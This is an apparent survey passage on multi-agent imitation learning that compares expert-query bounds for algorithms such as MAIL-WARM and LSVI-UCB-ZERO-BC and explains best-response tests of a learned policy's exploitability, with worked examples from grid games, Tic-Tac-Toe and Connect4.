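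In the three-state game with H = 100, about a third of the 300 targets are visits to s₃ at some later step. Once the program has learned that b₂ leads to s₃, about a third of the episodes or more visit that state, although the equilibrium never does. Cmax would be infinite for equilibrium demonstrations, but with the new data, player 2 visits s₃ under any deviation at most about three times as often as in the data.

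### Why the cloned policies are safe

The proof bounds the Nash gap by 2H times the sum of the players' errors over the H steps. Player 2's error at step h is the average distance between its learned policy and the expert's. This average is over the states reached when player 1 plays a best response to player 2's learned policy while player 2 follows the expert. The learner can't compute that best response, so it can't sample those states directly.

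Let d(s, a) be the probability that player 1 is in s and takes action a at step h under the best response, and let p(s, a) be the same probability in the exploration data. If D(s) is the distance between player 2's learned and expert policies in s, then

Σ d(s, a) · D(s) = Σ [d(s, a) / p(s, a)] · p(s, a) · D(s) ≤ 2SAH · Σ p(s, a) · D(s)

This step is the change of measure. The sum on the right is the average cloning error in the data, which shrinks in proportion to √(SA/N).

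The factor 2SAH comes from how the pool is built. For each state s and step h, a fraction 1/(SH) of the pool's policies are trained to reach s at step h. With enough training, they reach it on average at least half as often as the best possible policy, and they then choose each action with probability at least 1/A. Therefore no policy of player 1, including the unknown best response, reaches any state-action pair more than 2SAH times as often as it appears in the data.

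This guarantee leaves out states that no policy of player 1 reaches with more than a small probability δ. These states add at most SAδ to the error at each step, so the learner can ignore them by choosing a small enough δ.

Multiplying these factors gives a Nash gap of order H² · SAH · √(SA/N). To reduce the gap to g, MAIL-WARM needs on the order of H⁶S³A³/g² episodes. The expert acts H times in each episode, so Freihaut and colleagues count H⁷S³A³/g² queries.

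The dependence on g cannot be improved, because distinguishing two similar versions of Matching Pennies can take on the order of 1/g² queries to the expert.

The official count excludes the expert's actions in step 2. Training the program takes S · H · N₀ further episodes per player, and the bound for N₀ is of order H⁶S³A²/g. The expert plays live in all of them, which adds on the order of H⁸S⁴A²/g actions. This term grows more slowly than the official count as g shrinks, but it is larger unless g is below A/(SH).

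Freihaut and colleagues also extend the algorithm to n players with any rewards. One player explores at a time while experts control the rest, and the number of episodes in step 4 grows with n⁴ instead of exponentially. Finding a Nash equilibrium from scratch can require exponentially many samples, but the algorithm avoids this because the experts have already found one.

### LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC: exploring features instead of states

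A separate target for each state is impractical in a game such as chess. In LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC, Viano and colleagues instead use d known features of the same kind as in their analysis of cloning.

The exploring player again faces the live expert, but earns a bonus for unfamiliar features instead of for reaching a given state. The bonus is proportional to

√(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

where φ is the feature vector of the current state and action, and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over all earlier visits at the same step. Suppose the player has seen the features (1, 0) a hundred times and (0, 1) never. Then Λ has 101 and 1 on its diagonal, and the square root is about 0.1 for (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1). A new state with features (0.2, 0.8) gives 0.8. After a hundred visits to (0, 1), it would fall to about 0.08, even if the player had never been in the new state itself.

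The data from this exploration are also the data for cloning, so the method has no separate warm-up. With K episodes, the bonus for the least familiar direction that any deviation can produce shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. This replaces the feature coefficient C_φ,max, which can be infinite for fixed demonstrations. The total number of expert queries is of order

H⁷ · d⁴ · B⁴ / g²

where B limits the size of the game's unknown weights.

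The bound no longer contains the number of states, but whether this helps depends on the features. A separate feature for every state-action pair gives d = SA, so the bound contains S⁴A⁴, compared with S³A³ in MAIL-WARM's bound. For the small grid game with 72 states and four actions, d would be 288. Viano and colleagues also designed 80 features for this game based on similarities between positions. If B stays the same, using these features reduces the bound by a factor of (288/80)⁴, or about 168.

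The method extends to discounted infinite-horizon games, which MAIL-WARM's analysis doesn't cover. Viano and colleagues also adapt it to neural networks, taking the features from the last layer of a network that predicts future bonuses.

### How many queries the bounds require

The table compares the bounds, omitting constants and logarithms. The last column is for a small game with H = 10, ten states, two actions per player and a target gap of g = 1, where the largest possible gap is 20. For LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC, it assumes d = 5 and B = 1.

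| Method | Expert queries | If g is halved | Small game |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLADES | No bound | Unknown | Unknown |
| MAIL-BRO | H⁴SA²/g⁴ | 16 times as many | 400,000 |
| MURMAIL | H¹²S⁴A⁵/g⁸ | 256 times as many | 3.2 · 10¹⁷ |
| MAIL-WARM, without the warm-up | H⁷S³A³/g² | 4 times as many | 80 billion |
| LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC | H⁷d⁴B⁴/g² | 4 times as many | 6 billion |

MAIL-WARM's warm-up would add about 4 trillion expert actions in the small game, 50 times the official count.

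MAIL-BRO has the lowest number in the table because it leaves the hardest part of the problem to an oracle. Its bound may also understate the dependence on H, because the inequality behind it appears to treat the loss from each error as a constant, although one error can reduce the return by up to H. Using H instead would change H⁴ to H⁸ and raise MAIL-BRO's number to 4 billion. MURMAIL's analysis starts from the same inequality.

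MAIL-WARM's total is so large because its proof multiplies several worst-case assumptions. It assumes that an error can add H to the gap at each of H steps, and that the states a best response visits are SAH times rarer in the data. A gap of 1 in the small game then requires a cloning error of about 1/20,000. Reaching that accuracy takes on the order of 20,000² observations, multiplied by SA = 20 to account for the number of probabilities to learn.

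A game can require far fewer episodes than the worst-case bound. In the three-state game with H = 100, the theorem allows a ratio of 1,200 between visits under a deviation and visits in the data, but the actual ratio for s₃ is about 3. Because the number of episodes grows with the square of this ratio, this difference alone makes the bound about 160,000 times too large. Freihaut and colleagues leave open how far the powers of H, S and A can be reduced.

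The bounds also suggest that fixed demonstrations are the better choice when Cmax is below about HSA, or 200 in the small game. Cloning needs on the order of H⁵SA · Cmax²/g² recorded actions, which exceeds MAIL-WARM's official count only above that threshold. For future work, Viano and colleagues suggest an intermediate approach that starts from existing demonstrations and queries the expert only where they fall short.

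### Labels or live play

In BLADES, MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL, the learner's policies produce the states, and the expert says what it would do in them without having to act. A person can do this afterward from a recording, without risk and at any speed. BLADES compares whole probability distributions, which a program can report but a person would have to convey through many repeated answers. MURMAIL needs two independent answers in the same state. A person may repeat the first answer, which would make a randomizing expert look more different from the learner than it is.

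MAIL-WARM and LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC need an expert who plays complete episodes against an exploring opponent. The expert can act normally instead of imagining what they would do, but must play in real time against an opponent that may be trying to reach an absurd position or cause a collision. The expert must also keep to the same policy throughout. People tend to adapt to strange opponents, and if the expert does so, the data will no longer describe a single equilibrium.

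Either way, the numbers in the table are more practical for a software expert, such as a slow but accurate game solver, than for a human. Single-agent robotics has similar problems on a smaller scale. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that labeling every state takes substantial expert effort and describes two ways to reduce it. In one, the robot asks for help when its estimates cross a threshold, which works only if those estimates are accurate. In the other, the expert watches and takes over when the policy performs poorly.

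According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), when an expert takes over, constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, so experts find it difficult to give useful corrections. Live play in MAIL-WARM avoids this because the expert controls one player for the whole episode. In games, an expert who takes over only when something looks unsafe also gives no answers in states that look harmless but let an opponent exploit the learner.

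### Why a single agent gains more from known transitions

For a single agent, queries help less in the worst case, and knowing the transition rule helps more. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, compared three learners. The first has only N demonstrations, the second also knows the transition rule, and the third has no demonstrations but can query the expert during N episodes of its own.

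"Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning" proves that cloning a deterministic expert loses at most on the order of SH²/N in value relative to that expert, where S is the number of states, H the episode length and N the number of episodes. It also proves that queries can't improve this rate in the worst case. No matter how the learner chooses its N episodes, it may leave some states unvisited, and in those states it knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads.

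A learner that knows the transitions can work out which actions lead back to states the expert visited. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm, MIMIC-MD, copies the expert in states where it has seen the expert act. Elsewhere, it chooses actions that keep its distribution over states close to the expert's. For deterministic experts, this reduces the loss to the order of SH^(3/2)/N or H√(S/N), whichever is smaller. With ten states, H = 100 and 10,000 demonstrations, the loss falls from about 10 to about 1, ignoring constants. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) shows that no method can improve on H^(3/2)/N in general, even with only three states.

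*Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) and *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) both point out that queries can still help a single agent a great deal when mistakes are easy to correct. But easy recovery is not always enough, because for general policy classes, Foster and colleagues' lower bound on learning with queries holds even when u is 1.

In two-player zero-sum games, the worst cases look different:

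| What the learner has | Single agent: loss of payoff | Zero-sum game: Nash gap |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | SH²/N | Order H, however large N is |
| Demonstrations and known transitions | SH^(3/2)/N | Order H, however large N is |
| A queryable expert | SH²/N | Shrinks as 1/√N with MAIL-WARM |

A single agent that knows the transitions can stay near the states it has seen, but in a game, an opponent can take the learner to other states and keep it there. Knowing the transitions could still shorten MAIL-WARM's warm-up, because the algorithm would need fewer episodes to learn how to reach each state.

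## Measuring how exploitable the learned policy is

The bounds on expert queries hold for the worst possible game, so a particular learned policy may be much less exploitable than they suggest, or much more exploitable than its imitation error suggests. A developer who knows the agents' rewards can measure this by computing how much each agent would gain by deviating.

### The best-response test

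The test relies on the fact that a game becomes a single-agent problem once all agents but one have fixed policies:

1. Run the learned joint policy with every agent complying and record each agent's payoff Jᵢ(π).
2. Choose an agent i and freeze the policies of all the others.
3. Average over the frozen agents' actions to get agent i's rewards and transition probabilities.
4. Solve this single-agent problem for Bᵢ(π), the most that agent i can earn.
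5. Record the gain Bᵢ(π) − Jᵢ(π), along with what the other agents earn when agent i deviates.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every agent, and report the gains beside the value gap.

In a small game, step 4 works backward from the last step:

Vₕ(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₊₁(s′) ]

where r and P are the averages from step 3 and the value after the last step is 0. This takes about H · |S|² · |Aᵢ| multiplications, or roughly 200,000 for a game with 72 states, four actions and ten steps. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut and colleagues use the discounted version of this test. They freeze one player, run ordinary value iteration under the true rewards and then swap the roles.

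For a product policy, the largest gain is the Nash gap. In a two-player zero-sum game, the payoffs J₁ and J₂ cancel, so the two gains sum to B₁ + B₂.

For a correlated policy, the state in step 4 must include the agent's own recommendation, and step 3 must average over the others' actions given that recommendation. The largest gain is then the regret. This procedure finds the best deviation without listing all of them. MALICE and BLADES do list them, but those algorithms have to work without the rewards.

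### A worked example

In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut and colleagues simulate a variant of their three-state game that is easy to solve by hand. Player 2 can again avoid s₃, for a payoff of 0, by choosing b₁ in s₁. If player 2 chooses b₂, the players make one choice in s₃, and player 2 pays player 1 these amounts:

| In s₃ | Player 2: b₁ | Player 2: b₂ |
|---|---|---|
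| Player 1: a₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1: a₂ | 0 | −12 |

The expert plays a₁ in s₃, so player 2 would lose 1 by going there, and the demonstrations never include s₃. A tabular policy cloned from them therefore has both players mix evenly in that state.

In s₃, treated first as a game of its own, player 1 earns (1 + 1 + 0 − 12)/4 = −2.5 on average if both players follow their cloned policies, and player 2 earns 2.5. With player 2's policy fixed, player 1 can earn 1 from a₁ or −6 from a₂, so B₁ = 1 and the gain is 3.5. With player 1's policy fixed, player 2 can earn −0.5 from b₁ or (−1 + 12)/2 = 5.5 from b₂, so B₂ = 5.5 and the gain is 3. The Nash gap is 3.5 if defined as the larger of the two gains, or 6.5 if defined as their sum. The value gap is also 3.5, because player 1 earns −2.5 instead of the expert's 1.

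In the full game, the value gap disappears. The clone of player 2 has learned to choose b₁ in s₁, so compliant players never reach s₃:

| | Payoff under expert | Payoff under learned policy | Best response | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Player 1 has no influence on the choice in s₁ and cannot gain. Player 2 can earn 5.5 by choosing b₂ in both states, and player 1 loses the same amount.

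A single demonstration in s₃ would solve the problem, since the expert always plays a₁ there. If each recorded episode starts in s₃ with probability q, all N episodes miss it with probability (1 − q)^N, and the expected Nash gap is 5.5 · (1 − q)^N. With q = 1/4, the gap is about 1.3 after five episodes and 0.3 after ten. With q = 0, it stays at 5.5. Freihaut and colleagues' plot for this game comes from simulating when s₃ first appears, so it illustrates this formula rather than providing separate evidence for it.

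### A trained opponent gives a lower bound

Large games have too many states to run the backward calculation over all of them. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes local best response, a workaround from computer poker that infers which cards the frozen player may hold, searches a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a simple rule. The paper's own method is to train an opponent against the frozen policy with standard reinforcement learning.

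Either way, the opponent's payoff is only a lower bound on Bᵢ. If the opponent gains 0.4, the Nash gap is at least 0.4, apart from sampling error. If it gains nothing, the policy may be safe or the opponent may be weak. A useful check is to run the same training method in small games where the exact best response is known, as *Approximate exploitability* does.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the test to Solly, an agent that learned Liar's Poker by playing against itself. The researchers trained a separate opponent for each position at the table, always against a fixed version of Solly. Against a version trained for only 10,000 steps, the opponents averaged earnings of about 1.0 per round. The paper calls such results lower bounds, since an optimal opponent might find better exploits.

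Lower bounds are also an unreliable way to rank policies. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), one exploiter played against six copies of the same network. With a simple exploiter, two kinds of network trained by reinforcement learning were less exploitable than one trained by supervised learning. With the best exploiter found for each network, the ranking was no longer clear. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that the value function used against the supervised network was less accurate, which may have weakened the attacks on it.

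### Without the rewards

The test requires the agents' rewards, which an imitator usually doesn't know. Suppose the −12 in the worked example were a 1. The expert's policy would still be an equilibrium, and the demonstrations and the cloned policy would be the same. But player 1's even mix would earn at least 0.5 in s₃, so player 2 would lose by going there, and the Nash gap would be 0 instead of 5.5. No test based only on the demonstrations and the transition rule can distinguish these two games.

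In experiments, researchers hide the rewards from the learner and use them only for the test. A developer who doesn't know the rewards can repeat the test under several plausible reward functions, such as different trade-offs between travel time and fuel, and report the largest gain. If the expert can be queried and plays an equilibrium, MURMAIL's exploring opponent can give an upper bound on the gain without the rewards. This bound may be far too high, because many differences between the learner and the expert are harmless.

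### Why the imitation error is not enough

It would be convenient to skip the test and infer the Nash gap from the imitation error. The matrix above, played once on its own, shows the difficulty. Let the expert always play a₁ and b₁, and compare two learners whose occupancy measures differ from the expert's by the same amount:

| Learner's mistake | Mismatch | Player 1's gain | Player 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
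| Player 2 plays b₂ 10 percent of the time | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 plays a₂ 10 percent of the time | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

A mismatch of 0.2 is therefore compatible with a Nash gap of 0 and with one of 1.2. Bergerault and colleagues studied the best case, the smallest Nash gap that a given mismatch ε allows in a game G:

m(G, ε) = min NashGap(π), over all π whose occupancy measure is at distance exactly ε from that of some Nash equilibrium

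They prove that computing m is PPAD-hard, even for two-player, one-shot games with fully known payoffs. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though finding it may be hard. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is among the hardest problems in the class, and researchers believe no algorithm can do it in polynomial time.

The proof shows how a procedure that calls a program for computing m could find equilibria. The procedure goes through the actions one at a time, replacing each action's payoffs with a value worse than any other in the game and computing m again. If m rises, the approximate equilibrium needs that action. If not, the action stays ruled out. After one pass through both players' actions, the remaining actions are those an approximate equilibrium uses. A linear program then finds the equilibrium's probabilities, because a player must be almost indifferent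 among the actions they use.

Despite this result, the Nash gap of one specific policy is still easy to compute with the best-response test in a known game of moderate size. The difficulty arises when all that is known about the policy is its distance from an equilibrium. The theorem also allows upper bounds that are easy to compute but may be far from the true gap, such as the one for dominant strategies.

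### Cloning and MURMAIL as coverage varies

In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut and colleagues also used the seven-state version of their zero-sum game to test how coverage affects cloning. The game has one equilibrium that avoids s₁ and another that passes through it. Mixtures of equilibria are also equilibria in zero-sum games, so they could vary how often the expert visits s₁ without making it exploitable. Of the experts they tested, the one with the best coverage had each player choose evenly between the actions of the two equilibria, and the one with the worst never visited s₁.

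Cloning did worse as visits to s₁ became rarer. With no visits to s₁, MURMAIL still reduced the Nash gap, while cloning did not. When coverage was good, cloning could reach a low gap with less expert data than MURMAIL. Cloning also converged faster in a random game with ten states and three actions per player, where every episode started in a randomly chosen state.

### A race on a 3×3 grid

The next two papers use a grid game in which two players race to a corner. The first to arrive gets 1 and the other gets −1. The players cannot share a square, so the nine squares give 9 · 8 = 72 states. Each player has four moves. They start equally far from the goal, and neither can force a win.

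In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut and colleagues computed equilibria with a solver and used them as experts. One dataset came from a single equilibrium, and the other came from a mixture of several and covered more states. Cloning kept a constant Nash gap on both, though the gap was smaller with the mixture. The gap fell as MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM made more queries, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer. The results are averages over ten runs.

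Both interactive algorithms differed from the versions in the proofs. For MURMAIL, the researchers averaged 100 updates at a time. For MAIL-WARM, they used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, with only 100 iterations for each target state and step. Ignoring constants, the theoretical requirement for this grid is about six million episodes per target, multiplied by H⁶/g. The experiment supports exploring before cloning and suggests that the bound is very pessimistic for games like this one. One reason may be that many of the 72 states are unreachable as long as one player follows the expert.

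Viano and colleagues used the same grid to compare three sets of features:

| Features | Size | Cloning | LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per state and action | 288 features | Fails | Succeeds |
| Relations between positions | 80 features | Fails | Succeeds, with faster convergence |
| Learned by a "linear" network | 262 parameters | Nash gap falls to 0 | Not reported |

The 80 relational features consist of 20 yes-or-no facts for each of the four moves. They include the direction of the opponent and of the goal, whether either is next to the player, and whether the player is in a corner. These features seem sensible for a race, and cloning with them fit the training data perfectly. But the Nash gap stayed high, a problem that a developer would have missed by looking only at training accuracy.

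The third representation is a small network that passes nine numbers describing the board through layers of 12 and 6 units. It also normalizes each layer's output, which is a nonlinear operation, so the theory for linear features does not strictly apply.

### DQN-Explore-BC and two board games

For games too large for a table or hand-designed features, Viano and colleagues developed DQN-Explore-BC. Like LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC, it explores against the live expert and then clones the expert's moves. The features in the exploration bonus, however, come from the inner layers of a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each move. These features change as the network learns, so the exploration phase alternates between two steps:

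1. Train the network to predict future bonuses, and play games that favor moves with high predictions. Continue until the determinant of Λ, the matrix that sums up the features seen so far, has doubled. This is a sign that the network has seen substantially more of the feature space.
2. Update the features to those of the newly trained network, recompute Λ from the stored games and return to step 1.

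Playing random moves against the expert is sometimes enough. On a 5×5 grid, random exploration did slightly better than the network, and both quickly reached a Nash gap of zero. The network did better in a chain of states where the learner's weakness was at the end of one sequence of moves. A random player would find that sequence about once in 128 attempts. The network learned to follow it, and the cloned policy then had a Nash gap of zero.

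Tic-Tac-Toe has only 765 distinct positions when rotated and reflected boards are treated as the same, few enough for an exact test. With a perfect player as the expert, ordinary deep behavior cloning failed to minimize the Nash gap, while DQN-Explore-BC succeeded.

Connect4 has more than 4 · 10¹² positions, too many for the exact test. Viano and colleagues instead measured how often the learned first player won against six opponents. The strongest was an approximate best response built from a perfect solver. While its position is theoretically lost, this opponent plays random inferior moves that do not lose immediately, to lead the learner into unfamiliar positions. Once the learner makes a mistake that gives the opponent a winning position, the opponent plays perfectly. The other five opponents choose moves at random, with better moves more likely. The table gives the entropy of their choices,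 which would be 1.95 for uniformly random play.

| Opponent | Entropy | Win rate of DQN-Explore-BC | Win rate of cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | – | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 1.45 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 1.59 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 1.69 | 0.97 | 0.54 |

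Exploration clearly helps. The cloned policy won only about half of its games against a nearly random opponent, even though its expert never loses as first player.

But DQN-Explore-BC is still highly exploitable. The first player can force a win in Connect4, so B₁ is 1 whatever the second player has learned. The approximate best response lost 21 percent of its games against DQN-Explore-BC, so B₂ is at least −0.21 if all the other games were draws, and at least 0.58 if it won them all. The Nash gap, B₁ + B₂, is therefore at least 0.79 and possibly above 1.5, out of a maximum of 2. For cloning, the same calculation gives a gap of at least 1, and the full 2 if cloning lost every game. A stronger opponent might do better, because this one has no information about which mistakes the learner tends to make and finds them only by chance.

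### Human experts, teams and traffic

All these imitation experiments involve two players with opposite interests. Their experts are computed equilibria or perfect solvers, which can be queried in any position and never change their strategy. The experiments provide no evidence about human experts, who may be inconsistent or far from equilibrium, or about games with three or more players.

Applied research on teams and traffic has mostly pursued goals other than low exploitability. According to Freihaut and colleagues, earlier empirical methods, including MAGAIL, MA-AIRL and the cooperative method MIFQ, were not designed to learn a Nash equilibrium. Song and colleagues evaluated MAGAIL by payoff, even in competitive tasks. Bergerault and colleagues mention driving simulation and robots among pedestrians as applications of multi-agent imitation, but warn that simple extensions of single-agent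 methods offer no guarantee against strategic behavior.

Measuring payoff is enough for a team whose members always follow the learned policy, but simulated traffic can closely resemble recordings in which nobody tried to exploit the others and still be exploitable. A best-response test would go further than checking whether simulated drivers stay realistic when one car does something new. It would fix the policies of all the simulated drivers but one, train that driver to shorten its own trip, and report both the time it saves and the delay it causes the others.
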